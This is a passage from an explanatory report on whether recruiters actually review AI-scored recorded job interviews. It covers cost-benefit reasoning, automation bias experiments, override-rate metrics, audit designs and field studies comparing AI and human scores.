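| Applicant's tier | Chance of changing the decision (*p*) | Gain to the recruiter (*G*) | Expected gain (*p* × *G*) | Worth £5 of time? |
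|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10% | £200 | £20 | Yes |
| Middle | 20% | £100 | £20 | Yes |
| Low | 1% | £100 | £1 | No |

Watching a recording is worth more in the top tier because it may keep the recruiter from sending a weak candidate to the hiring manager, who would notice. In the low tier, the recruiter would have to watch 100 recordings, at a cost of £500, to find one person worth advancing, which would gain only £100.

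The rule also explains some exceptions. If the higher tiers contain too few good people, finding another becomes more valuable. Once the gain rises above £500, even a 1% chance of changing the decision justifies watching a recording. HireVue's workflow chart follows the same logic in its instructions for the low tier. Without scores, a recruiter can't tell which recordings have that 1% chance, so watching is worth more across the whole pool. Watching is less worthwhile when interviews are longer. A 35-minute recording costs £17.50 to watch, so the expected gain is only slightly more than the cost even in the top and middle tiers.

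This calculation leaves out the applicant's loss. Suppose a wrongly rejected applicant loses a chance at a job worth £2,000 to them. Adding that to the recruiter's £100 raises the expected gain from watching a low-tier recording from £1 to £21 (0.01 × £2,100), well above the £5 cost. But the recruiter pays the £5, and £20 of the expected gain goes to the applicant.

That comparison exaggerates the benefit to society, because the number of jobs is usually fixed. If a recruiter reverses one applicant's rejection, another applicant may lose the job, so the net gain is a better match between person and job, plus whatever value people attach to fair treatment. That gain could be much less than £2,000. But the recruiter still doesn't take the rejected applicant's interests into account.

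Recruiters may not fully weigh the employer's interests either when deciding whether to watch a recording. A good hire can benefit an employer for years, but managers may judge the recruiter on how fast the job is filled. One participant in the study by İlhan and colleagues said that recruitment in consultancies works to targets. SHRM reports that early users of AI interviewers have focused heavily on efficiency, and TechTarget points out that candidates for warehouse, retail and restaurant jobs may go elsewhere if they don't hear back quickly. These sources document pressure to hire quickly, but none of them measured whether recruiters under more pressure watch fewer recordings. The link to unwatched interviews is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one.

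### Trust in the score

The rule depends on how likely the recruiter *thinks* it is that watching the recording will change the decision. A recruiter who thinks the software is almost always right will see little point in checking it.

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025 about generative AI, which produces text such as summaries and interview questions. Many rarely questioned what it produced. One recruiter said she trusted her screening tool, so she didn't have to double-check whom it filtered out. Another said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants a bot had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it to.

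Both comments were about screening applications, not recorded interviews. A third recruiter described a closer case, in which he used AI to take notes in his live interviews. The software kept transcripts, but he said "it's very uncommon that someone will actually go and review them". He had been present at those interviews, whereas in a recorded automated interview nobody from the employer has heard the answers before the summary arrives.

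Trust varied among the 22 recruiters, and one said she didn't trust AI in screening at all. The researchers recruited 19 of them by contacting 560 people on LinkedIn, so the interviews can show how some recruiters think but not how common each attitude is. Fewer than half of the HR leaders in HireVue's 2026 survey trusted AI systems, so many recruiters may rely on a score they don't fully trust because checking it takes too long.

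Vendors encourage recruiters to trust the scores. HireVue tells customers who disagree with a score that the model "is better at predicting than human evaluators" and that this accounts for most perceived differences, though it also admits that the model can be wrong. A recruiter who believes the model predicts better than she does has two reasons not to watch the recording: the score is probably right, and if her own impression differs, she is probably mistaken.

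Some trust in the AI may be justified. Aka and colleagues had an independent expert assess 60 recorded interviews, and the expert agreed with the AI on 96.1% of skill classifications. But they were judging only whether a candidate had shown any proficiency in a skill, which is much easier than ranking hundreds of people. Good software can also make people less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites earlier evidence of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel" when they had higher-quality AI.

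### Mistakes that leave no trace

Recruiters might discover that their trust in the software was misplaced if they saw all its mistakes, but they see only the ones where it scores a weak applicant too highly. That person may do badly in the next interview or in the job, and somebody notices. When the software scores a strong applicant too low, the applicant is rejected and the employer never learns how well they would have done.

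An employer can't tell from its ordinary records whether it is rejecting good applicants. Two employers could each receive 1,000 applications and advance the same 100 people. The 900 rejected by the first might include nobody who would have been any good, while the 900 rejected by the second include 50 who would have been excellent. Both employers would have the same new staff, performance reviews and time to hire.

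The benefits that employers reported to the ICO included faster hiring, better performance by candidates in the final stages and improved staff retention. Performance and retention were measured only among people who had passed the automated stage, so both could improve even while the software rejected many suitable applicants.

Updating the software doesn't necessarily help. HireVue offers to fine-tune a model by combining an employer's interviews with data on its hires' job performance, but no such data exists for rejected applicants. If a model gives low scores to people who explain things in an unusual way, the employer will hire few of them and will have little evidence that the scores were wrong. This is an inference from the method, since HireVue does not report how often it happens.

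A recruiter who watched the recordings might find that a low-scoring applicant gave an impressive answer. But to learn whether low scorers could do the job, the employer would have to hire some and compare their performance with that of other staff.

Applicants rarely supply the missing information. The Greenhouse survey found that many never get an answer after an AI interview. People who don't know their score, or whether the employer has rejected them, have little basis for a complaint.

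Researchers can sometimes trace what happened to rejected applicants. Five months after the second micro1 experiment, Aka and colleagues checked candidates' LinkedIn profiles for new jobs and found them for 21% of those who had failed the AI interview and 23% of those who had passed. These nearly equal figures don't show that the AI misjudged anyone, because finding a job depends on much besides ability, including how hard a person is looking. But an employer could also check what happened to the people it turned down, if it had a reason to.

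### Whose job is it to watch?

The recruiter, the hiring manager and the vendor could each make sure that a person reviews the recordings, but each may reasonably assume that another is doing it.

The recruiter who described the unread transcripts also told Surati and colleagues that he puts an AI summary of each interview in the candidate's file for the hiring manager. A manager may assume that the recruiter has checked the summary, while the recruiter may expect the manager to open the transcript if anything looks odd. Another participant, a director of recruitment, said his team had used an AI-generated scoring guide without noticing that one item didn't belong there. The mistake led to inappropriate candidate rankings. That case documents a failure to check AI output. Confusion over who is responsible may also leave recorded interviews unchecked, but this is an inference.

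Vendors such as HireVue leave the decision to the employer, although the ICO now expects vendors to review how the design and marketing of their tools affect human involvement. Employers may not know what to ask for. An analyst told SHRM that 95% of AI interviewer buyers are first-time buyers.

The usual division of labour also means that the person best able to judge some of the recordings is unlikely to watch them. In the hiring process that Aka and colleagues describe, a generalist recruiter chooses the shortlist, and a hiring manager with expertise in the field interviews only the people on it. A software engineer who gives a correct but unusual answer may get a low score, and the recruiter who sees that score may not know enough to question it. The hiring manager might recognise that the answer is good, but has no reason to open the recording of someone who is not on the shortlist.

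## When a person does review a score, does it change the decision?

A recruiter who opens a low-scoring applicant's recording may still reject the applicant mainly because of the score. Hiring experiments have produced mixed results on how strongly people follow software. In one, people's choices matched heavily biased recommendations about 90% of the time. In another, professionals followed the software only slightly more often than they would have by chance, but they still began to favour men when its recommendations favoured men. Most of these experiments used CVs or short profiles, so they give only indirect evidence about recorded interviews.

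### Two ways a review can fail

Automation bias can affect a review at two points. The reviewer may never look for information that contradicts the software, or may find it and defer to the software anyway.

Suppose the software puts an applicant for a call-centre job in the bottom tier because the transcript garbled her best answer. One recruiter sees the tier, skims the transcript and rejects her. Another plays the recording and hears a good answer, but rejects her too because he assumes the model detected a weakness he missed. A rule that recruiters must play every recording might have changed the first recruiter's decision, but it would not have changed the second's, since he had already listened and deferred to the score.

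A reviewer can have good reason to agree with the software. They may disagree at first, think again and conclude that the score was right. To detect automation bias, researchers therefore need cases where they know the right answer or know that the candidates are equally good.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems overly optimistic. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a reviewer needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to change it. The recruiter who skimmed the transcript lacked that understanding, while the one who deferred had both understanding and control but still didn't act.

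### Equally good candidates and a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond when software favours one race. They recruited US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had usable data from 528. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two CVs belonged to White men and two to men of one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). In an earlier test, other participants had rated the work histories on these four CVs as similarly strong. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified.

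Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often the two were White. Each participant did the task once without AI recommendations and three times with simulated ones. Some recommendations treated the groups equally. Others had either a moderate bias based on tests of three real language models or the reverse of that bias. The most extreme recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

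| Software's recommendations | White majority chosen, high-paid jobs | White majority chosen, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the software was moderately biased, participants favoured White candidates at almost the same rate as it did. They resisted its extreme recommendations a little but still followed them most of the time.

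The 90% figure overstates the software's influence, because participants chose a White majority for high-paid jobs 49% of the time without a recommendation. The effect was still very large, since the software raised the share by 41 percentage points out of a possible 51, changing about four-fifths of the choices it could have changed.

However, the participants had little reason to overrule the software in any single case. The four main candidates were about equally good, so following the recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie. The harm appears only across many decisions, when every tie is broken the same way. The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate to follow the software's recommendation.

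Some participants also paid little attention. They chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original trials (345 of 2,300), and the researchers excluded those trials. The participants were members of the public, although TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* calls them recruiters. About 39% reported a small amount of experience in hiring or managing staff. In an exploratory analysis, this experience made no detectable difference to their choices.

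People's opinions of the software did not reliably indicate how much it affected them. Among participants who said the recommendations were not important to their decisions, extreme recommendations that fitted common stereotypes about race and status shifted choices by only 4 points on average. Equally extreme recommendations that went against the stereotypes shifted them by 49 points. These participants seem to have resisted the bias they could recognise but not the one they weren't expecting. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson similarly concludes that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious.

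### Professionals who mostly ignored the software

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different result from an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to.

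The applicants were real people who had already taken a test. For the hiring version, they had five minutes to add as many sets of four numbers as they could. HR staff saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The staff earned more if an applicant they chose had done well on the sums.

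About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that used neither characteristic.

Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time.

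The generic AI still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, while those who used it tended to favour men. It also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. Professionals who used the fair AI no longer favoured women, but they still discriminated by nationality.

A small influence on each choice can have a large total effect. If software switched 5% of choices between a man and a woman from the woman to the man, 50 women would lose a place in every 1,000 such choices. An employer checking individual decisions would still see its staff often disagree with the software, and might reasonably conclude that they were deciding independently.

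The professionals also had biases of their own. Both Germans and Italians tended to say they preferred applicants of their own nationality, and such preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. When they overrode the fair AI, they did so partly to favour the kinds of applicants they liked.

The 55% and 90% figures measure different things in different tasks. Wilson and colleagues showed people equally good candidates and gave them little time, and the software simply recommended some of the candidates. The Commission's experiment gave professionals a short table of differences between two applicants, asked them beforehand what they valued, and showed how the AI had graded each characteristic. The Commission's conditions probably made it easier to disagree with the AI, although neither experiment tested this.

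### Can better software make people less careful?

The idea that recruiters might "fall asleep at the wheel" comes from an older experiment. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua paid 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' maths, so he knew which decisions were correct.

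He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or none, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. They assessed the first four applications without AI and the next eight with it, learning after each whether they had been right. The last 32 came without feedback and formed the main test. More accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

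Recruiters had to click buttons to open sections of an applicant's CV, so Dell'Acqua could record what they looked at as well as what they decided. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the applications and were more likely to select the applicant it recommended. They also made less accurate decisions than recruiters with the worse AI. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

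Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model. Let *P* be the probability that a candidate is good, given the AI's signal. Checking the candidate costs the recruiter *C*, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1, and always reveals the truth. The recruiter checks only if

*C* < *P* < 1 − *C*

The AI's signal, *s*, runs from 0 to 1, and *a* measures how precise the AI is. If half of all candidates are good, then

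*P* = *s*^(*a*−1) ÷ [*s*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)]

Suppose checking costs 0.1 and the signal is 0.7. With a fairly imprecise AI (*a* = 2), *P* is 70%, which is below 90%, so the recruiter checks and makes the right decision. With a more precise AI (*a* = 4), the same signal raises *P* to 93%. The recruiter now accepts the candidate without checking and is wrong 7% of the time, so in this case the more precise AI leads to worse decisions.

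The result depends on the assumption that checking always reveals the truth. If a recruiter who checked were right only 80% of the time, she would do better to accept the precise AI's answer. In the model, some distrust of AI is also useful, because a recruiter who underestimates the software checks more often. In the Commission's experiment, by contrast, distrust cost the professionals money.

Popular accounts have made the finding sound stronger than it does in Dell'Acqua's own summary, which compares only the better AI with the worse one. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a passage from *Co-Intelligence* in which Ethan Mollick describes recruiters with high-quality AI as "lazy, careless, and less skilled" and their decisions as worse than those of recruiters with low-quality AI or none.

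By his accuracy figures, a recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time. To beat that, recruiters with the worse AI would have had to correct more than 40% of its errors without making any new ones. If they didn't, recruiters with the better AI must have been right less than 85% of the time, which means they overruled some correct recommendations. Some of them may therefore have been paying attention but judging wrongly.

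### Recruiters who looked beyond the list

Evidence from everyday recruiting is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* examined 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software searched a database of CVs and recommended 100 people for the recruiter to contact. Recruiters could also search the database themselves, and they skipped the recommendations altogether for 21,695 vacancies, or 37%.

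The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal rates. The ratio was 0.813 when recruiters skipped the software's list and 0.854 when they looked at the list and then searched for more people. Automatically contacting the people at the top of the list would have produced a ratio of 0.699.

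The gap between 0.813 and 0.854 is weak evidence that software and recruiters do better together, because recruiters chose when to use the list. They chose partly by industry and by how difficult the vacancy seemed, and either factor could affect the ratio.

Comparing choices within the vacancies where recruiters used the list avoids this problem. There, automatic contact would have produced a ratio of 0.710. The people recruiters chose from the list had a ratio of 0.791, and those they found through their own searches had one of 0.876. Recruiters reduced the gender gap in the software's list, and reduced it further when they looked elsewhere.

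A ratio closer to 1 doesn't necessarily mean a better choice of candidates, because the measure doesn't adjust for qualifications and Jobindex doesn't know who got the job. Still, more equal lists didn't lead to fewer positive replies from the people contacted.

Jobindex recruiters also worked under different conditions from someone reviewing scored interviews. They were looking for about 15 to 25 people to contact and could search the whole database. The system hid names, photos and gender in the search results. A recruiter with a ranked list of recordings can also look below the cut-off, but reviewing each candidate takes longer, and the recording reveals much of what Jobindex hid.

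### What makes people look harder?

Telling recruiters that software makes mistakes may help. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters who knew that their AI was wrong about a quarter of the time worked harder than those with a more accurate one. He varied the real accuracy along with the stated accuracy, so the experiment can't show what would happen if an employer only added a warning to good software. The Commission's professionals received a clear warning about discrimination, but the generic AI still influenced them.

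There is limited evidence that training helps. Half of the participants in the study by Wilson and colleagues took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test is a short sorting task that measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use it in bias training. The researchers report that taking it first could increase the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotypes by 13%, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant. Participants also chose candidates in the same session as the test, so the study didn't test whether training still has an effect six months later.

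Feedback may matter more. Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the less accurate AI learned to work with it and improved. Thirteen of the professionals in the Commission's experiment joined follow-up interviews and workshops, where they complained of getting no feedback on their own performance or the AI's and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. Employers rarely have such feedback for the applicants they reject.

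Earlier studies reviewed by Wilson and colleagues found that explaining a recommendation sometimes reduces excessive reliance on AI, depending on the type of explanation, and that explanations are more useful when a task is hard. The Commission's professionals saw an explanation with every recommendation.

Some recruiters are sceptical of AI without any encouragement. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* cites research in which recruiters trusted advice from human experts more than advice from AI. In the Commission's follow-up interviews, professionals were most willing to let AI analyse data and least willing to let it judge personal qualities, and they questioned whether it could rate interviews at all.

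None of these four studies tested whether people review more carefully when they must justify their decision to someone, or when they see the applicant's answers before the score. Both are plausible. A recruiter who writes down her own rating before seeing the score can compare the two, and would have to knowingly change her mind to defer to the score.

### How much applies to recordings?

The finding that recommendations influence people probably applies to recorded interviews, because reviewers again have to weigh their own impression against the software's, though the size of the effect may differ. Reading a CV in the study by Wilson and colleagues took about a minute, while watching an interview can take ten. Dell'Acqua's model predicts less checking when checking takes more effort. If *C* rises from 0.1 to 0.35 in the earlier example, the recruiter checks only when she is less than 65%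 sure. Even with the less precise AI she is already 70% sure, so she stops checking.

A clear, confident answer in a recording could persuade a recruiter that the score is wrong more readily than a line on a CV would. The applicant's accent or appearance could also persuade her, though these are poor reasons to reject a score. Whether she defers to the score therefore doesn't show whether she or the software is right.

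In most of the experiments, participants had to make a decision about every applicant. Recruiters with a ranked list of recordings can stop before they reach the low scorers, and the ICO's evidence suggests that many do. The experiments may therefore understate how often human review fails because nobody opens the applicant's recording.

Jabarian and Henkel's field experiment came closest to what a recruiter does with an AI interview. But it varied whether a person or an AI conducted the interview, not the information recruiters saw about the interview's quality, so it doesn't measure how far recruiters defer to a score.

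### What a low override rate can hide

A low override rate does not by itself show that an employer's reviewers are deferring to the tool. A rate of 1% or 2% could result from rubber-stamping or from careful review of a very accurate tool.

The override rate depends on how often the software is wrong (*e*), what share of its errors reviewers correct (*d*), and what share of its correct recommendations they wrongly reverse (*f*):

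override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The invented figures below show how two very different employers could have the same rate.

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Software errors | 20 | 200 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 18 | 20 |
| Correct recommendations that reviewers reverse | 10 | 8 |
| Total overrides | 28 | 28 |
| Override rate | 2.8% | 2.8% |
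| Software errors that remain | 2 | 180 |

Employer A, whose reviewers catch 90% of its software's errors, can have the same override rate as Employer B, whose reviewers catch only 10%. This can happen if A's software is good, so its reviewers have few errors to find, while B's software is poor and its reviewers miss most of the errors.

A high override rate can be misleading too. A reviewer who reversed one in five recommendations at random would have a 20% override rate without considering anyone's answers. The professionals in the Commission's experiment often disagreed with the AI, but its bias affected their choices as a group.

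Employers can't solve the problem by treating the reviewer's decision as the correct answer. Zhao and Wei (2026) caution in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that agreement with a human does not guarantee accuracy. If a reviewer defers to the software, comparing the software with her decisions will make it look accurate.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains why automation bias is hard to prove. To show that software wrongly influenced a decision, someone has to know what the decision should have been, and in hiring, people may disagree about which outcome is fair. The article concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove automation bias. That may be true for a past decision about one applicant, but an employer can test how its reviewers generally behave.

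### Telling careful review from rubber-stamping

One test is to hide the score from reviewers for a random sample of applicants. If they advance 15% of bottom-tier applicants when they can't see the score and 2% when they can, the score is influencing them. Wilson and colleagues similarly compared choices made with and without recommendations. This kind of comparison doesn't show whether the influence improves decisions.

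An employer can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting known errors. It could take a recording that several trained people had rated highly without seeing the software's score, give it a bottom-tier score, and place it among ordinary cases. It would also include recordings whose scores those raters agreed were correct. Gaube and colleagues' standard of appropriate reliance requires both kinds of recording, because a good reviewer should correct wrong scores and leave correct ones alone.

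A log of opened recordings would then help to explain the results. Suppose four reviewers each receive 20 planted errors and 20 correct scores.

| Reviewer | Planted errors opened | Planted errors corrected | Correct scores reversed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 17 | 1 | Reviews carefully |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | Doesn't look |
| C | 20 | 3 | 0 | Looks but defers, or can't recognise a good answer |
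| D | 20 | 10 | 10 | Reverses scores almost at random |

B and C would both have low override rates in ordinary work. To find out why C missed so many errors, the employer could ask C to rate similar recordings without seeing their scores. If C rates the strong ones highly, C is probably deferring to the scores. If not, C probably needs training or better knowledge of the job.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. A reviewer who misses all 20 planted errors might still catch as many as about 14% of such errors in the long run (0.86^20 is roughly 5%). Reviewers who know about the test may work more carefully than usual. An obvious planted error, such as another applicant's transcript, is also easier to spot than a good answer that the software slightly underrated.

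## Would hiring be more accurate or fairer if people watched more recordings?

Recruiters would probably not choose better people on average if they watched more recordings. In the most direct test so far, a commercial tool's scores predicted applicants' later careers better than the scores of professional recruiters who had watched or listened to the same interviews. But such tools can still fail badly on individual interviews, and anyone who played the recordings would notice some of these failures.

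The answer therefore depends on what the review is for. An employer may want people to watch recordings to choose better staff, catch malfunctions, treat groups fairly or give rejected applicants a proper reason. Evidence about one of these purposes often has little bearing on the others.

### Recruiters and software score the same interviews

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They sent most applicants a link to a recorded interview with five questions and up to two minutes for each answer. Recruiters and an AI tool then scored the 1,019 completed interviews independently. The paper doesn't name the tool, but the tool closely resembles HireVue's. It scores only the transcript, uses the same five-level scale, and belongs to a platform that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies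 used at the time.

The four recruiters probably worked more carefully than many reviewers do. They were experienced evaluators from an international recruitment firm, and they used the platform's scoring guide and rated each answer separately. They didn't know that software was scoring the same interviews, so they couldn't defer to it. When all four rated the same 100 applicants, their scores had a correlation of 0.66. They broadly agreed, but an applicant's score still depended partly on who watched.

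About a year after people applied, the researchers searched for them on LinkedIn and found about 80%. The table shows how much more likely each outcome was for applicants who scored one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the gap between an average applicant and one who outscores five out of six others.

| Outcome on LinkedIn | Higher AI score | Higher human score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 percentage points | +3.9 points |
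| Found work (applicants who had been unemployed) | +7.9 points | +1.2 points |
| Senior job title | +6.1 points | −1.2 points |

All three AI figures are statistically distinguishable from zero, but only the first human figure is. The paper describes the AI scores as generally at least twice as predictive as the human ones, although the ratio is 1.8 for a new job or role.

The AI and human scores often disagreed, with a correlation of only 0.43. When the researchers put both in one model of who got a new job, the AI score kept nearly all its predictive power and the human score lost most of its own. If the AI rated an applicant one standard deviation above average and the recruiter rated them one below, the model predicts a 50% chance of a new job (43.8 + 6.8 − 0.9). If the ratings are reversed, the predicted chance is 38% (43.8 − 6.8 + 0.9).

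An employer who takes this result at face value has good reason not to let recruiters overrule the tool. Aka and colleagues cite earlier evidence for the same conclusion. In a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, managers who overrode a job-test score hired people who left sooner than those the algorithm would have selected. How long people stay matters more to an employer than a LinkedIn update, but the scores in that study came from tests rather than interviews.

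### Why did the recruiters do worse?

Avery and colleagues found that recruiters seemed to form an opinion early and stick to it (anchoring). Their scores for the first answer correlated at more than 0.80 with their scores for each later answer, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Some correlation is natural, since people who answer one question well often answer the next one well too. But the recruiters' later scores added almost nothing to predicting who would get a new job, while the AI's later scores added something. If recruiters decide after one answer, watching the other four takes time and changes little.

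Recruiters' scores also varied with the time of day. They started low in the late morning, rose around midday, levelled off in the afternoon and rose again in the evening. Recruiters saw applicants in random order, so differences between applicants are unlikely to explain the pattern. The scores also predicted new jobs less well as the day went on.

Finally, the recruiters used too little of the scale. Nearly half of their scores fell between 3 and 4 out of 5. So many applicants tied that the top 10% and the top 25% had the same cut-off score, which about a quarter of all applicants met. An employer who could take only 10% would have needed another way to choose among them.

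Having several recruiters watch each interview would only partly close the gap between human and AI scores. Human scores had a correlation of about 0.08 with getting a new job, compared with 0.14 for the AI's. Removing all the disagreement between recruiters would raise the human figure to just under 0.10 (0.077 ÷ √0.66).

The software outperformed people even though it had learned from them. Its developer trained it on experts' ratings of more than 125,000 interviews. A model fitted to that many ratings probably keeps what the experts had in common and averages out their individual quirks and the effects of fatigue. If so, the software did better because it pooled many people's judgment, which one recruiter watching one recording can't do.

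Only four recruiters took part, though, and they were paid a fixed wage to score. A hiring manager who knows the job and will have to work with the person hired might watch more closely or notice different things.

### Does a new job prove merit?

LinkedIn can show whether applicants found work, but not whether they were good at it. The "new job or role" measure counts any change of title or employer, so it treats a move from one bad job to another as a success but not a decision to turn down offers and stay in a good job.

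Whether applicants find a job also depends on how hard they look for one. In the second micro1 experiment, applicants who completed but failed the AI interview were more likely to report a new job five months later than those who never completed it (21% versus 16%). Aka and colleagues suggest that people who complete the interview are more motivated to find a job.

More worryingly, the AI scores may have predicted success partly because other employers used the same software. Many large companies in the applicants' job market were customers of this platform. An applicant whose typical answers scored well here probably scored well elsewhere too, and those scores may have helped them get a job. The paper doesn't test for this effect, so its size is unknown. Most other weaknesses of LinkedIn data affect the human and AI scores alike, but this one would favour the AI.

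Both sets of scores were weak predictors. The AI score explained 2% of the variation in who got a new job, and the human score explained 0.6%. In a direct test, the difference between them was statistically significant only at the loose 10% level for the two outcomes the researchers had registered in advance. The difference was much clearer for seniority, but the researchers added that outcome later, and a senior title may reflect a career the applicant had built before applying.

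These doubts make the AI's lead less certain, but nothing in the study suggests that an employer would choose better staff by having recruiters score more interviews from scratch.

### Two experiments that kept people in charge

Two other field experiments produced good results for AI, but in both of them people still made the hiring decisions.

Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Human recruiters assessed every applicant's interview and standardised test before deciding whom to hire. According to *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's business school, Chicago Booth, applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely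 to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be working there after 30 days.

The AI's advantage was in asking questions. Its interviews were more structured and consistent than human interviewers' but still adapted to each applicant, and Jabarian and Henkel link this to recruiters receiving more job-relevant information. However, eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from AI interviews as notes from human ones.

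Aka and colleagues tested what recruiters do with an AI interviewer's report. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned applicants either to recruiters who saw only a résumé and an automated résumé score or to recruiters who also saw the AI report. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted applicants without knowing which recruiters had chosen them. The pass rate was 46% for applicants whose recruiters had the report and 29% for the others.

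That difference of 17.5 percentage points comes from only 140 finalists, so the true figure could be close to zero or about twice as large. In the second experiment, 34% of finalists passed after ordinary screening and 54% passed after a process that included the AI interview. With 35 finalists in each group, chance could account for the gap.

The report helped most with applicants who had short work histories. In micro1's historical data, Aka and colleagues tested how often a statistical model would rank a person who passed the final interview above one who failed. Adding the AI ratings raised this from 62% to 79% for junior jobs and from 78% to 86% for other jobs. A faulty interview probably also harms junior applicants more, because little else in their files could contradict it.

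The three studies differ in who asked the questions and who judged the answers:

| Study | Who asked the questions | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Avery and colleagues | Software, in recorded interviews | Recruiters and AI, separately |
| Jabarian and Henkel | A person or an AI interviewer | People |
| Aka and colleagues, first experiment | An AI interviewer | People, with or without the AI report |

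Neither Jabarian and Henkel nor Aka and colleagues included a group of applicants for whom software alone made the decision. Their results therefore can't show that an employer could drop human review, and they don't show that watching recordings helps. The recruiters on micro1 could improve their shortlists by reading the report, and they typically didn't open the video or transcript.

No published experiment appears to test the choice employers face between letting the score decide and requiring a recruiter, who can also see the score, to play the recording and decide. Such an experiment would assign half of a set of scored interviews to each method. The employer would then need to hire some people from both groups and compare their work.

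Such an experiment might also show that review doesn't mainly help people whom software has underrated. The independent expert who checked micro1's skill ratings disagreed with only seven of the 180. In all seven, the AI had credited the applicant with a skill that the expert couldn't find, so correcting the errors would have hurt the applicants' chances.

### Faults that a recording reveals

A tool can be right more often than recruiters and still fail completely for some applicants, and an average accuracy figure would not show those failures. In 2025, for example, an AI interviewer kept repeating "vertical bar pilates" to Kendiana Colin, so her replies could not have been a fair test of her ability to sell gym memberships.

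Software can also score an interview that makes no sense. In 2021 the journalist Hilke Schellmann reported in MIT Technology Review that she had answered an English-language interview by reading aloud in German, and that the software still gave her 6 out of 9 for her English. Any English-speaking recruiter who listened would have noticed the problem within seconds. Products have changed a great deal since then, so the case is not a guide to current error rates.

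More recent evidence comes from Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026. The campaign group tested free trial versions of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. Its staff sent the same CV to ten identical job listings. On Talenteria, one CV for a legal job received scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. With a cut-off of 6, the same person would have failed twice and passed eight times.

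The group then tried Talenteria's AI video interviewer, giving the same scripted answers in 16 sessions. Scores for the legal job ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. The interviews weren't quite identical, because the AI asked different follow-up questions. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), the testers answered all of these with the same promise to get back to the interviewer. That reply may have suited some questions better than others, which could explain part of the variation in scores.

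The interviewer also malfunctioned, sometimes stopping until the applicant prompted it and sometimes asking the same question twice in a row. Talenteria told Privacy International that it has since updated its AI models, scoring and interview software, so the current product may behave differently. Talenteria (2026) describes its product as a support tool for recruiters, not a replacement for them.

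A recruiter who played these recordings would have noticed the pauses and repeated questions at once, but not the inconsistent scoring, because each recording comes with only one score. If she watched an interview that had scored 4.9, she couldn't know that the same answers had received 6.0 in another session. The best way to find that fault is to run the same recording through the software ten times and compare the scores, which doesn't require anyone to watch it.

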